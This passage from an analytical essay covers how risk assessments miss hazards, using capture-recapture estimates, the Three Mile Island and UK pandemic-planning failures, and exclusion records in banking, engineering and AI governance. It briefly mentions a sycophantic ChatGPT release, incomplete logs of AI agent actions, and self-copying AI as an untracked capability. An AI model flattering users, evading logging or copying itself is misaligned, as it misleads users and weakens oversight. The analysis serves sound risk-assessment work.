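The rule is reasonable when the new possibility is unrelated to the old ones. But if the team realises that some of what it had been calling wrong advice is really flattery, it makes more sense to take all 10 points from wrong advice, which gives 40%, 30% and 20%. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have argued along these lines that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general rule, because becoming aware of something new can also be evidence about the old possibilities.

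A catch-all makes the revision easier. If the team had set aside 10% for unlisted causes, it could give sycophancy 6 of those percentage points and leave the named causes and their ratios unchanged. But it should be cautious about leaving the catch-all at 4%, because finding one serious omission shows that its list was worse than it thought. It could reasonably restore the catch-all to 10% and reduce the three original causes to about 42%, 25% and 17%.

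The team can use the rule to divide the loss, but not to work out how much probability the new risk deserves or how many more risks are missing.

### Estimating the number of unseen hazards from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Risk assessors can estimate the number of hazards in a system the same way, by asking two teams to assess it independently.

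Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half of them. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 30 must be half of the total, so there are 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 10 that neither team found. Douglas Chapman's version of the estimate corrects for small numbers by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. Here it gives 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or about 59.5 hazards in total.

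Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. Researchers have also begun to apply it to AI. Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions a study that used it to estimate how complete an AI model's security audit was.

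The method assumes that each team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other team found it. Two teams using the same taxonomy break this assumption. Say a system has 60 hazards, but the taxonomy covers only 40 of them and neither team looks any further. One team finds 32, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The estimate is 32 × 30 / 24 = 40, which is the number of hazards in the taxonomy, not in the system. Since the teams have found 38 between them, they will conclude that they missed two hazards, when they missed 22.

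The error goes the other way if the teams avoid each other's subjects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers searched for citations once by label and once by name. Only 21% of the citations found by label were also found by name, because an author who cites a result by its label doesn't need to name it as well. An overlap that is small for this reason pushes the estimate up. The same would happen if a company asked one team to look for security problems and the other to look for social harms.

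The hazards must also be about equally easy to find. Imagine 60 hazards again, 30 obvious and 30 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average each team finds 30, and about 24.6 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 24.6, or roughly 37. Together the teams have found about 35, so they will think they have nearly finished, although about 25 hazards are still missing, almost all of them obscure.

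An estimate of what is missing doesn't show when the conditions it depends on have failed. Theodoro used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, then simulated different kinds of missing records. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one of them couldn't record, the 95% interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the conditions by examining how the logs work.

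For AI risk assessments, this means choosing teams that think differently. Two groups of engineers with the same checklist will find many of the same risks, which can make their list look more complete than it is. The overlap between the findings of engineers and nurses, each group working in its own way, would be a better guide to what is missing. Using different AI models may also help. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects that researchers had planted in a set of instructions. Each company's model had blind spots, but none were shared, so together the models found every defect. This is encouraging, but the test could only include defects that somebody had already thought of.

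### Estimating the chance that the next incident is new

Capture-recapture needs two lists, but Good-Turing estimation needs only one, as long as that list shows how often each type of event has occurred. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events recorded.

If researchers classify 100 AI incidents and find 12 types that occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 12%. The estimate comes from picking one of the 100 incidents at random and treating it as the last to occur. There is a 12% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 99, in which case it would have looked new.

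This gives an assessor a catch-all probability based on data. Reverse Bayesianism leaves that number open, but once it is set, the known types can share the remaining 88% in proportion to how often they have occurred. The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing or how harmful they are, and the next new type might be as minor as a chatbot being rude in an unfamiliar way.

Good-Turing assumes that incidents are independent draws from a process that doesn't change, which AI incidents clearly aren't. When companies release a new kind of product, such as agents that can spend a user's money, new types of failure become possible, and an estimate based on chatbot incidents will be too low. Reports also come in waves. If journalists add 100 stories about one type of fake image that was already common in the collection, the estimate falls from 12% to 6%, even though unseen types of incident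 are no less likely to occur.

The 12% also refers only to reported incidents. Emotional dependence and other slow harms seldom enter the collections, so the estimate provides almost no information about them.

The result also depends heavily on the categories. A coder using broader categories might put the 12 unusual incidents into four groups of three. No type would then have occurred only once, and the estimated chance of a new type of incident would be zero. It would be sensible to have two people classify the incidents independently and to publish both estimates. If one gets 12% and the other gets zero, readers will at least know that the figure mostly reflects how the coders drew their categories.

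### Two teams in one clinic

Healthcare researchers have tried capture-recapture on real risk assessments. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues studied a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They ran two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups had different members but the same facilitators and map of the service's work.

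One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which people ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), a longer method in which people also score each possible failure for likelihood and severity.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
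| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

If partial matches count as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the HFMEA group's. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious, the SWIFT group fully identified none and partly identified five. It missed the other seven, one of which was recording the wrong dose.

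Potts and colleagues estimate from this overlap that there may be 190 risks in all. The two lists contain about 110 different ones, which would leave 80 that neither group found. The estimate is sensitive to what counts as the same risk. Counting every partial match as a full match would lower it to about 150, and counting none of them as matches would raise it to nearly 260. This sensitivity matters because the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

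Even 190 is probably too low, because both groups worked from a map that covered only the steps under the clinic's own control. Earlier investigations had found that some of the worst problems arose in communication with other services, especially family doctors, and both lists largely omitted these. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

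The HFMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue, but "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and never returned to it. The final list included the problem only in a narrower form, as a failure to make sure that patients understood a new dose.

The study can't show which method is better, since the workshops also differed in length and membership. These differences hardly matter for judging completeness, because two nearly complete lists would have been much more alike.

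Another way to check a list is to compare it with what later goes wrong, or with what has already gone wrong elsewhere. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this for two hospital teams that had assessed the use of two antibiotics. The hospitals' database contained 22 relevant incidents from three years, and 13 of them (59%) were of types the teams had listed. With so few incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common failure in the database, which neither team had listed.

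Such comparisons require more than one method, and most assessors use only one. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies relied on a single technique. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) advises against using hazard analysis alone for AI. The warfarin study suggests that adding a second method needn't take much effort. SWIFT took five people two hours and found 33 risks that the longer workshop had missed.

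## Cases from nuclear power and pandemic planning

Comparing two lists that disagree, like those from the London clinic, shows that risks are missing but not whether the missing ones matter. Disaster investigators, by contrast, already know what went wrong, and they search old documents to find out whether anyone saw it coming and why nobody prepared. Two well-documented cases are the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19.

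### Reactors designed for the largest leak

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so water must keep flowing over it. If too much water leaks out, the fuel can melt. In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed plants by checking that they could withstand a fixed set of "design basis accidents". The most demanding was a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. Companies also had to calculate the effects of smaller breaks, but the large break mostly determined what the emergency pumps had to do and dominated safety analysis.

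The reasoning was, correctly, that pumps able to cope with a huge leak could easily cope with a small one. But a large break empties the reactor so quickly that the safety systems have to work automatically, whereas a small leak can last for hours, giving operators time to misunderstand it and turn the pumps down. The combination of a small leak and operator error received little attention in the design basis accidents.

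### What the Reactor Safety Study included

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, concluded that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that upset normal operation, such as a failed pump) all contributed substantially to the risk. It combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a fault and follow its possible consequences. The study based its calculations on two plants, neither of which had a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island.

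Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, six months before the Three Mile Island accident. Their group of seven included past critics and defenders of the study. They found that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's conclusions about transients, small leaks and human error.

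The NRC had acted on part of the study. In one type of reactor, a check valve problem contributed most to the chance of a meltdown, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. A faulty valve is easy to act on because an engineer can fix it and report that the job is done. Preparing operators for small leaks would have meant changing training, instructions and research at the same time, which may be why it had to wait.

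Lewis and colleagues also had many criticisms of the study itself. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. They doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. They accepted that no such study can be complete, but said it is important to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions add little to the risk.

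The study made reactors look more dangerous than they were through one of its omissions, which was that operators can improvise during an accident, as they did in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A list of things that can go wrong may therefore leave out ways of recovering as well as further dangers.

In January 1979, about two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that its peer review had been inadequate.

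### The warnings after Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, causing a small leak. Water was escaping, but the gauge that operators relied on showed the level rising, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water towards it. The operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at low power, and the fuel was undamaged.

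Devanney's *A Little Background*, a strongly opinionated blog post, names the people at Babcock & Wilcox who argued about this event. On 1 November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer, sent a polite memo suggesting that the company warn its customers. Frank Walters, who worked in a different department that handled operators' training and instructions, replied sarcastically that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo.

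Devanney sees this exchange as a turf war. It may simply be that the engineers who understood the danger had no authority over the instructions, which were written by people who did not think there was a danger. Either way, the company did not give operators the more precise instructions its own engineers wanted. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power producer, had separately raised questions about how operators might respond to a leak.

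On 28 March 1979 a pump failure at Three Mile Island caused the same kind of valve to open, and it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the gauge reading rise and cut them back, as their colleagues in Ohio had done. This time the reactor was near full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half the fuel melted. The thick containment building held, so little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took over a decade and cost about $1 billion.

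*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, poor training and inadequate procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these weaknesses but considered most of them unimportant given its licensing strategy. If regulators judge safety mainly by whether a plant can survive a large pipe break, they will see a confusing gauge as a minor problem.

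Experts had already listed the accident's main causes, but this information did not reach the people who could have acted on it, so the accident is a poor example of a risk that experts failed to list.

| Document or policy | Small leaks | Operators' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis accidents | Included, but large breaks dominated | Little attention |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | An important part of the risk | An important part of the risk |
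| NRC priorities in 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues | Not adequately reflected | Not adequately reflected |
| Babcock & Wilcox training | Did not stress that a stuck relief valve causes one | Too little guidance on when to keep the emergency pumps running |

The accident is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the study's estimates. The study's central estimate was about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about a 1.5% chance of a meltdown in the first 300 reactor-years, roughly the American experience with large commercial reactors by 1978. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 7%. This fits the reviewers' suspicion that the range was too narrow, but a single accident could also have been bad luck.

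### Two diseases in the British risk assessment

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face. Before 2020 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, coordinated it. Officials grouped similar risks rather than trying to include every one. They gave each group a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which had to be likely and representative enough to deserve a place.

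*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains that there were two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was a limited outbreak of a new infection other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: other casualties | Other new infection: deaths | Other new infection: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
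| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 figures, the other infection is much deadlier than influenza for each person who catches it, with one death for every 10 casualties compared with one for every 40. Influenza kills about 4,000 times as many people in total only because the officials assumed that it would spread and the other infection would not. The assessment did not include a disease other than influenza that spread the way influenza does.

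The assumption came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which was caused by a coronavirus and ended after about 8,000 known cases worldwide. In February 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that an outbreak on this scale was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials then used the limit of what the committee could estimate as the size of the worst case. Hallett calls it a significant error to base the scenario only on SARS.

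Others had criticised the method. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that readers might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the assessment was a better guide to handling emergencies than to preventing them, a point he often repeated. Both criticisms were good, but neither critic warned that the assessment left out a coronavirus pandemic.

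The assessments also gave officials an apparent reason not to worry, repeatedly stating from 2008 to 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and received only interim plans that two public health agencies had drawn up in 2003 and 2014 for SARS and a related disease, MERS. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not independently check the British assessment. Scottish officials replaced its population figures with Scottish ones, Northern Ireland took the same approach, and Wales relied on the British document. All three governments accepted the two scenarios without looking for a third.

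### Was a plan for influenza good enough?

Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020. Hallett concludes that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, the first time a pandemic tested it. More than 200,000 people in Britain died, about 1,000 times the number in the 2019 scenario for a new infection but about a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario. The planners had imagined a large enough disaster, but only from influenza.

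Defenders of planning for influenza argue that the plans would work for other diseases too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She also thought that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff time than her unit had.

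This is partly right. Overfull hospitals, absent workers and a shortage of mortuary space are similar problems whatever the virus. Officials had also drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and much of it went into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Planning for influenza first was also sensible. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is.

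The defence fails for measures that stop a disease from spreading. The influenza scenario assumed mass illness and left out the effect of countermeasures. The 2019 scenario for a new infection did include contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate the people a patient has met, but only for an outbreak of about 2,000 casualties. Neither British scenario combined contact tracing with a vast epidemic, so officials who looked at either one alone had no reason to ask how to trace contacts for a whole country.

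A third scenario alone might not have fixed this. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, blamed a "doctrine" that the government could not prevent mass illness. If officials had written a coronavirus scenario under that doctrine, they might have planned for more burials and still had no system for mass testing.

Hallett rejects several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", a disaster too far outside experience to foresee, because SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people. That makes a coronavirus pandemic an excluded item. Planners couldn't know its exact timing or biology, but they could still have asked what would happen if the next such virus spread more easily.

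There is more dispute about how much weight planners should give to likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, advised against using likelihood as the main way to set priorities, and Hallett agrees. Planners can't ignore likelihood entirely, since people can imagine any number of unlikely catastrophes. The better objection is that the figures were too uncertain to exclude anything. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the 20th century. No other respiratory disease had caused a comparable pandemic, but even if the chance of one had also been 3% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of going a century without one. The historical record was therefore too short to show that other pandemics were much less likely.

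The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its 2022 assessment, so it evidently could find the staff to write them once the need was obvious. In its response to the Inquiry, it says it has since strengthened the assessment again and brought in more outside challenge.

### The concerns that never mattered

These cases show how a list can leave out or play down something important. They cannot show how often this happens, because there are no public inquiries into risks that officials dropped and that then caused no trouble.

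The missing denominator is the total number of concerns that assessors set aside, including those that never mattered. Suppose an organisation keeps 20 concerns on its list and excludes 500, with the following results after 20 years.

| | Caused serious harm | Did not | Share that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 listed concerns | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 500 excluded concerns | 2 | 498 | 0.4% |

Investigators would find two disasters that began with an excluded concern, and they could write a damning report about each. Yet this organisation chose well, because a listed concern was about 60 times as likely to cause serious harm. Now suppose that it had excluded only eight concerns and that two of them caused the same disasters. The share would be 25%, no better than if it had picked its list at random. The two damning reports could be identical in both situations. (Even the full table is slightly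 unfair to the organisation, because preparation may have prevented some of the listed harms.)

There is some evidence that the total number of warnings about nuclear power was large. Lewis and colleagues complained that responsible comments on reactor safety were lost in "a sea of others", since people used the term "peer comment" for anything that anyone wrote, with or without evidence. They thought that part of the NRC's staff had developed a siege mentality as a result. The staff had to find the good warnings among many bad ones, which is easy to forget when blaming an official for missing a particular good one.

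In the same review, Lewis and colleagues called an accident sequence significant if it at least doubled the overall risk. In the three years after the Reactor Safety Study, analysts had recalculated several known sequences, but nobody had shown that a new one was significant. The study's team also estimated that the known sequences it had dropped as improbable added little risk in total, though the reviewers did not check this. Some reviewers still had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be confident.

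This count of technical sequences over three years suggests that most of what the study left out was unimportant. But the count doesn't cover warnings inside companies or risks in other fields.

Researchers could estimate the denominator more directly by collecting the minutes and consultation responses from several dozen old assessments and listing every concern the assessors dropped. People who didn't know what happened later would rate how serious each concern looked, and others would find out which ones went on to cause harm. The results would show how often dropped concerns led to harm and whether anyone could have picked out those concerns in advance. The study would work only where organisations had written down what they dropped.

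### How clear were the warnings?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the pruned fault trees, demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew an outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

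Investigators read documents already knowing what happened. The Covid-19 Inquiry considered more than 18,000 documents relevant to its first set of hearings. In that many documents, a reader who knows about the pandemic will probably find some sentences that seem to predict it.

Documents written before an event give some protection against hindsight, because the outcome cannot have influenced their wording. It can still influence which sentences people quote. The remark by Lewis and colleagues about transients, small leaks and human error now looks like a forecast of Three Mile Island, but in September 1978 it was an example under one of about 17 findings, near others about statistics, earthquakes and the spread of radioactive material. An official had no particular reason to act on that finding first.

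The warnings inside Babcock & Wilcox are harder to explain away. Kelly and Dunn were writing about a mistake that operators had already made at a plant, and sending customers better instructions was a specific, cheap remedy. People could see it was worth doing without foreseeing the accident.

The evidence in the British case is more vulnerable to hindsight bias. Before 2020, an official could have taken SARS and MERS as proof that coronaviruses were dangerous or as proof that coronavirus outbreaks stayed small. The expert committee's 2013 caveat is the strongest evidence that officials should have prepared for a larger outbreak, because the committee wrote it without knowing what would follow.

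Knowing that earlier incidents ended harmlessly can also make a warning look weaker. Walters dismissed Kelly's concern because nothing bad had happened at Davis-Besse. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island. Nine harmless cases are weak evidence of safety, even though someone who ignored the problem would have been right each time. Similarly, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a young technology is safe.

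When a warning is cheap to check, it hardly matters how many other warnings turn out to be useless. Suppose it had cost Babcock & Wilcox $100,000 to investigate a warning properly and write to its customers. Since the clean-up bill was $1 billion, investigating every warning would have been worthwhile if more than one in 10,000 led to a change that prevented such an accident. British officials could have added a third disease scenario almost as cheaply. But a permanent system for testing and tracing a whole population would have cost far more, every year, and the same money could have been spent on many other dropped risks. To decide how many of them to prepare for, a government needs at least a rough idea of how often the risks it drops turn out to matter.

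## Keeping a record of what was excluded

An organisation can learn how often the risks it drops turn out to matter only if someone writes them down when they are dropped. An exclusion record is a maintained list of excluded items, with the reason for excluding each one and the condition for reopening it. Several existing practices do part of this, and they differ most in what happens after someone makes an entry.

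| Practice | What people record | Who reviews it | How often | What forces action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risks not in VaR" in banking | Risks that a bank's loss model misses | The bank and its regulator | At least every quarter | The bank must hold extra capital |
| Hazard logs in engineering | Every hazard anyone has identified, including closed ones | A safety committee | At "regular intervals" and after incidents | Equipment should not enter service until someone has formally judged its risks |
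| Excluded-study lists in research | Studies readers might expect to find, and why they are missing | Peer reviewers and readers | At publication and at each update | A missing list can lower the review's quality rating |
| Signposts in planning | Events that would show an assumption is failing | The planners | As often as they choose | Only what the planners agreed in advance |
| The US government's AI risk framework | Risks that nobody will or can measure | Whoever the organisation chooses | No fixed interval | Nothing, because the framework is voluntary |
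| OpenAI's Research Categories | Five capabilities that don't qualify for tracking | The Safety Advisory Group | "Periodically" | Very little |

### Risks not in VaR

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the trading loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in 100. Some banks have permission to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they need to cover losses. But if a model includes interest rates and leaves out the gap between two similar rates, the estimate omits any losses from that gap, however large they could be.

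The Bank of England supervises banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2020) describes how banks should deal with these omissions:

1. At least once a quarter, the bank lists the risks that its model misses or captures badly.
2. The regulator reviews the list and may tell the bank to add others.
3. The bank estimates the possible loss from each risk. It uses a VaR calculation if it has enough data, and otherwise a stress test, which estimates the loss in a severe scenario.
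4. The bank holds extra capital against the result.

When the bank lacks data on a risk, it measures the risk differently, but the risk stays on the list and still costs the bank money. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, however, exclude any risk that nobody can measure.

The bank also can't assume that the listed losses will partly cancel out. Suppose two unrelated risks could cost £3 million and £4 million. An ordinary model might put the combined figure at £5 million (√(3² + 4²) = 5), because both are unlikely to go badly wrong on the same day. If the risks are outside the model, the bank has to count the full £7 million, which gives it a reason to improve the model instead of leaving the risks on the list for years.

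Another rule rewards banks for listing risks early. Regulators count the days on which a bank loses more than its VaR estimate, and too many such days raise its capital requirement. The regulator may agree to ignore a day if the loss came from a risk that the model missed but that the bank had already listed and held capital against.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2026), which takes effect in January 2028, renames the framework "risks not in models" and expects each bank to keep a single inventory of its models' assumptions and limitations. The inventory must include any fixed numbers that experts chose by judgement, and the bank must be able to show it readily to senior managers and the regulator. The bank will have to hold extra capital only for the missing risks that it assesses as material. It makes sense to list everything and require capital only for material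 risks, but a bank will be able to hold less capital by calling a risk immaterial, so much will depend on how closely the regulator checks. The details may still change. According to the news site FIN, the regulator was consulting in June 2026 on the underlying model rules, including how to identify risks that banks can't model.

An AI company couldn't simply copy this, because the capital that absorbs a trading loss can't undo a death. It could instead lower its limit on the risks it has listed. If it accepted at most a 6% chance of a catastrophe in a year and put the excluded risks at 1%, it would have to keep the listed risks to 5%. The 1% would be a rough guess, but exclusions would at least reduce how much listed risk the company could accept.

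### Hazard logs

Engineers who build ships, aircraft and other dangerous equipment keep a hazard log, a continually updated record of what could go wrong and what they have done about it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), staff should keep the entry for a hazard that no longer seems relevant, but close it, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and explain why.

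The label on an excluded hazard should determine when assessors revisit it. They should revisit an out-of-scope hazard when people use the system in a new way. For example, if a developer assessed a chatbot only as an office assistant, a rise in questions about medicines should prompt assessors to reopen the entry on medical advice. They should revisit a hazard judged not credible when there is new evidence, such as a near miss.

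Under the procedure, staff don't have to record a condition for reopening a closed hazard, but they are supposed to update the log when they change the design, a relevant incident occurs or new information arrives. A project safety committee regularly reviews outstanding issues, which don't include closed hazards, so a closed hazard could easily stay closed for years unless someone connected it with a new event.

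Another useful rule is that when a hazard falls outside a project's remit, the project informs whoever is responsible for it and records having done so. When OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its main safety framework, it named the policies and investigations that would deal with them, but a reader can't tell who accepted responsibility for them.

The log's strongest rule is that someone must formally judge each risk to be as low as reasonably practicable before the equipment enters service. The ministry allows exceptions only under strict guidelines. An unresolved entry can therefore delay a project, at least in principle.

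The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how badly this can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly. According to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving a hot-air duct, had both labels.

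The danger was on the list, with its own number, but the aircraft kept flying. Haddon-Cave describes the work as a "tickbox" exercise by people who assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of successful flights was safe.

The health service in England uses hazard logs for software. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to show what happened to each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps so that reviewers can follow the changes. The underlying standards date from 2009, and thousands of trained clinical safety officers now work with them. But in 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists consistently said that the means of enforcing the standards were insufficient. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that every group also found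 important subjects missing from the standards, including AI governance.

### Excluded studies and signposts

In a systematic review, reviewers gather the research on a question under rules they set in advance. Under PRISMA, a widely used reporting guideline, they should cite excluded studies that might appear to qualify and explain why they excluded them. Readers who know the field can then look up a study missing from the review and judge whether the reason was good.

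The words "might appear to qualify" keep the list short. A list of everything the team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository rejected in its first search would have more than 17,000 entries, nearly all irrelevant, while a list of the documents it rejected after reading them in full would have 48. An AI company could apply the same test and record only the excluded concerns that an informed reader might expect its assessment to cover.

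The pressure on reviewers to publish the list is mostly reputational. Under AMSTAR 2, a checklist researchers use to judge systematic reviews, an unexplained exclusion is a potentially critical flaw, and one critical flaw is enough to reduce confidence in a review to "low". But nobody has to reconsider an excluded study. Researchers who update a review normally search for new work and may never return to a paper their predecessors rejected.

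Assumption-based planning deals with reopening more directly. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed the method for the US Army around 1990. Planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could plausibly fail. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events that would show the assumption weakening. They also choose actions to take now, some to keep the assumption true and others to limit the damage if it fails.

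The warnings before Three Mile Island show what a signpost could have added. Babcock & Wilcox could have written down the assumption that operators would keep the emergency pumps running during a small leak. An obvious signpost would have been any event in which operators turned them down. Operators did this at Davis-Besse in 1977, 18 months before the accident. If the company had already agreed that such an event was a warning, the training department would have found it harder to argue that the operators had done the right thing.

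Signposts only help with assumptions that planners have noticed. Someone also has to keep watching for the signposts after the plan is finished, and that person needs enough authority to make colleagues review the plan again.

### Risks that nobody will or can measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for part of an exclusion record in its AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations first list a system's risks in a stage called "Map", then choose ways to measure them, starting with the most significant. The current text of NIST's *Measure* adds that they should properly document any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". In accompanying advice, NIST asks them to justify each decision not to measure a risk and to record metrics they considered but didn't use.

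Such a record would have helped OpenAI before it released the sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025. If staff had followed the NIST text, the release documents would have included a line such as "Sycophancy was not measured because we have not built a test." Managers would have read it alongside the good results from the other tests, and some might have taken the expert testers' unease more seriously.

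NIST also distinguishes between risks that "will not" be measured and those that "cannot" be. The distinction is worth copying because a manager can quickly reverse a decision not to spend money or time on measuring a risk, whereas a risk the company cannot measure needs research.

The provision applies only to risks that an organisation has already listed in the Map stage, so it misses any concern that didn't fit a category or that the organisation ruled out of scope. NIST also doesn't set a review date or a condition for trying again. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, so an organisation can ignore the provision without penalty. NIST's separate profile for generative AI contains a similar request to track risks that organisations can't measure, listed as action MS-1.1-009 on myctrl.tools.

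NIST is revising the framework, so it could easily add a review date and a reopening condition. Other recent documents have not supplied them. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general published in October 2026, explains how departments can feed their risk registers into a profile for the whole organisation. The method manages risks that someone has already accepted onto a register. Some entries will presumably be merged or dropped when the registers are combined, and that would be a natural point to record exclusions.

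In their 2026 survey of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting for a possible later edition to keep the work manageable. Other AI projects include parts of an exclusion record. The Centre for Future Generations published the uncertainties it left out of its core set, with a reason for each, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* would require assessors to document the reasoning behind expert judgements. Neither by itself commits anyone to revisit an exclusion on a particular date.

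### How far OpenAI's Research Categories go

OpenAI's Research Categories are the nearest thing to an exclusion record in its main safety framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises to periodically review the latest research on each of the five capabilities in these categories. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change.

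OpenAI also gives a "potential response" for each capability. For AI that can act for long periods without direction, it would require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model reached a High or Critical threshold in any Tracked Category. This trigger is usable because the company already tests for those thresholds. For AI that copies itself, the response is to make the capability a Tracked Category, but OpenAI doesn't say what result would lead it to do so. A staff member who found that a model could copy itself onto one outside server would not know whether that was enough.

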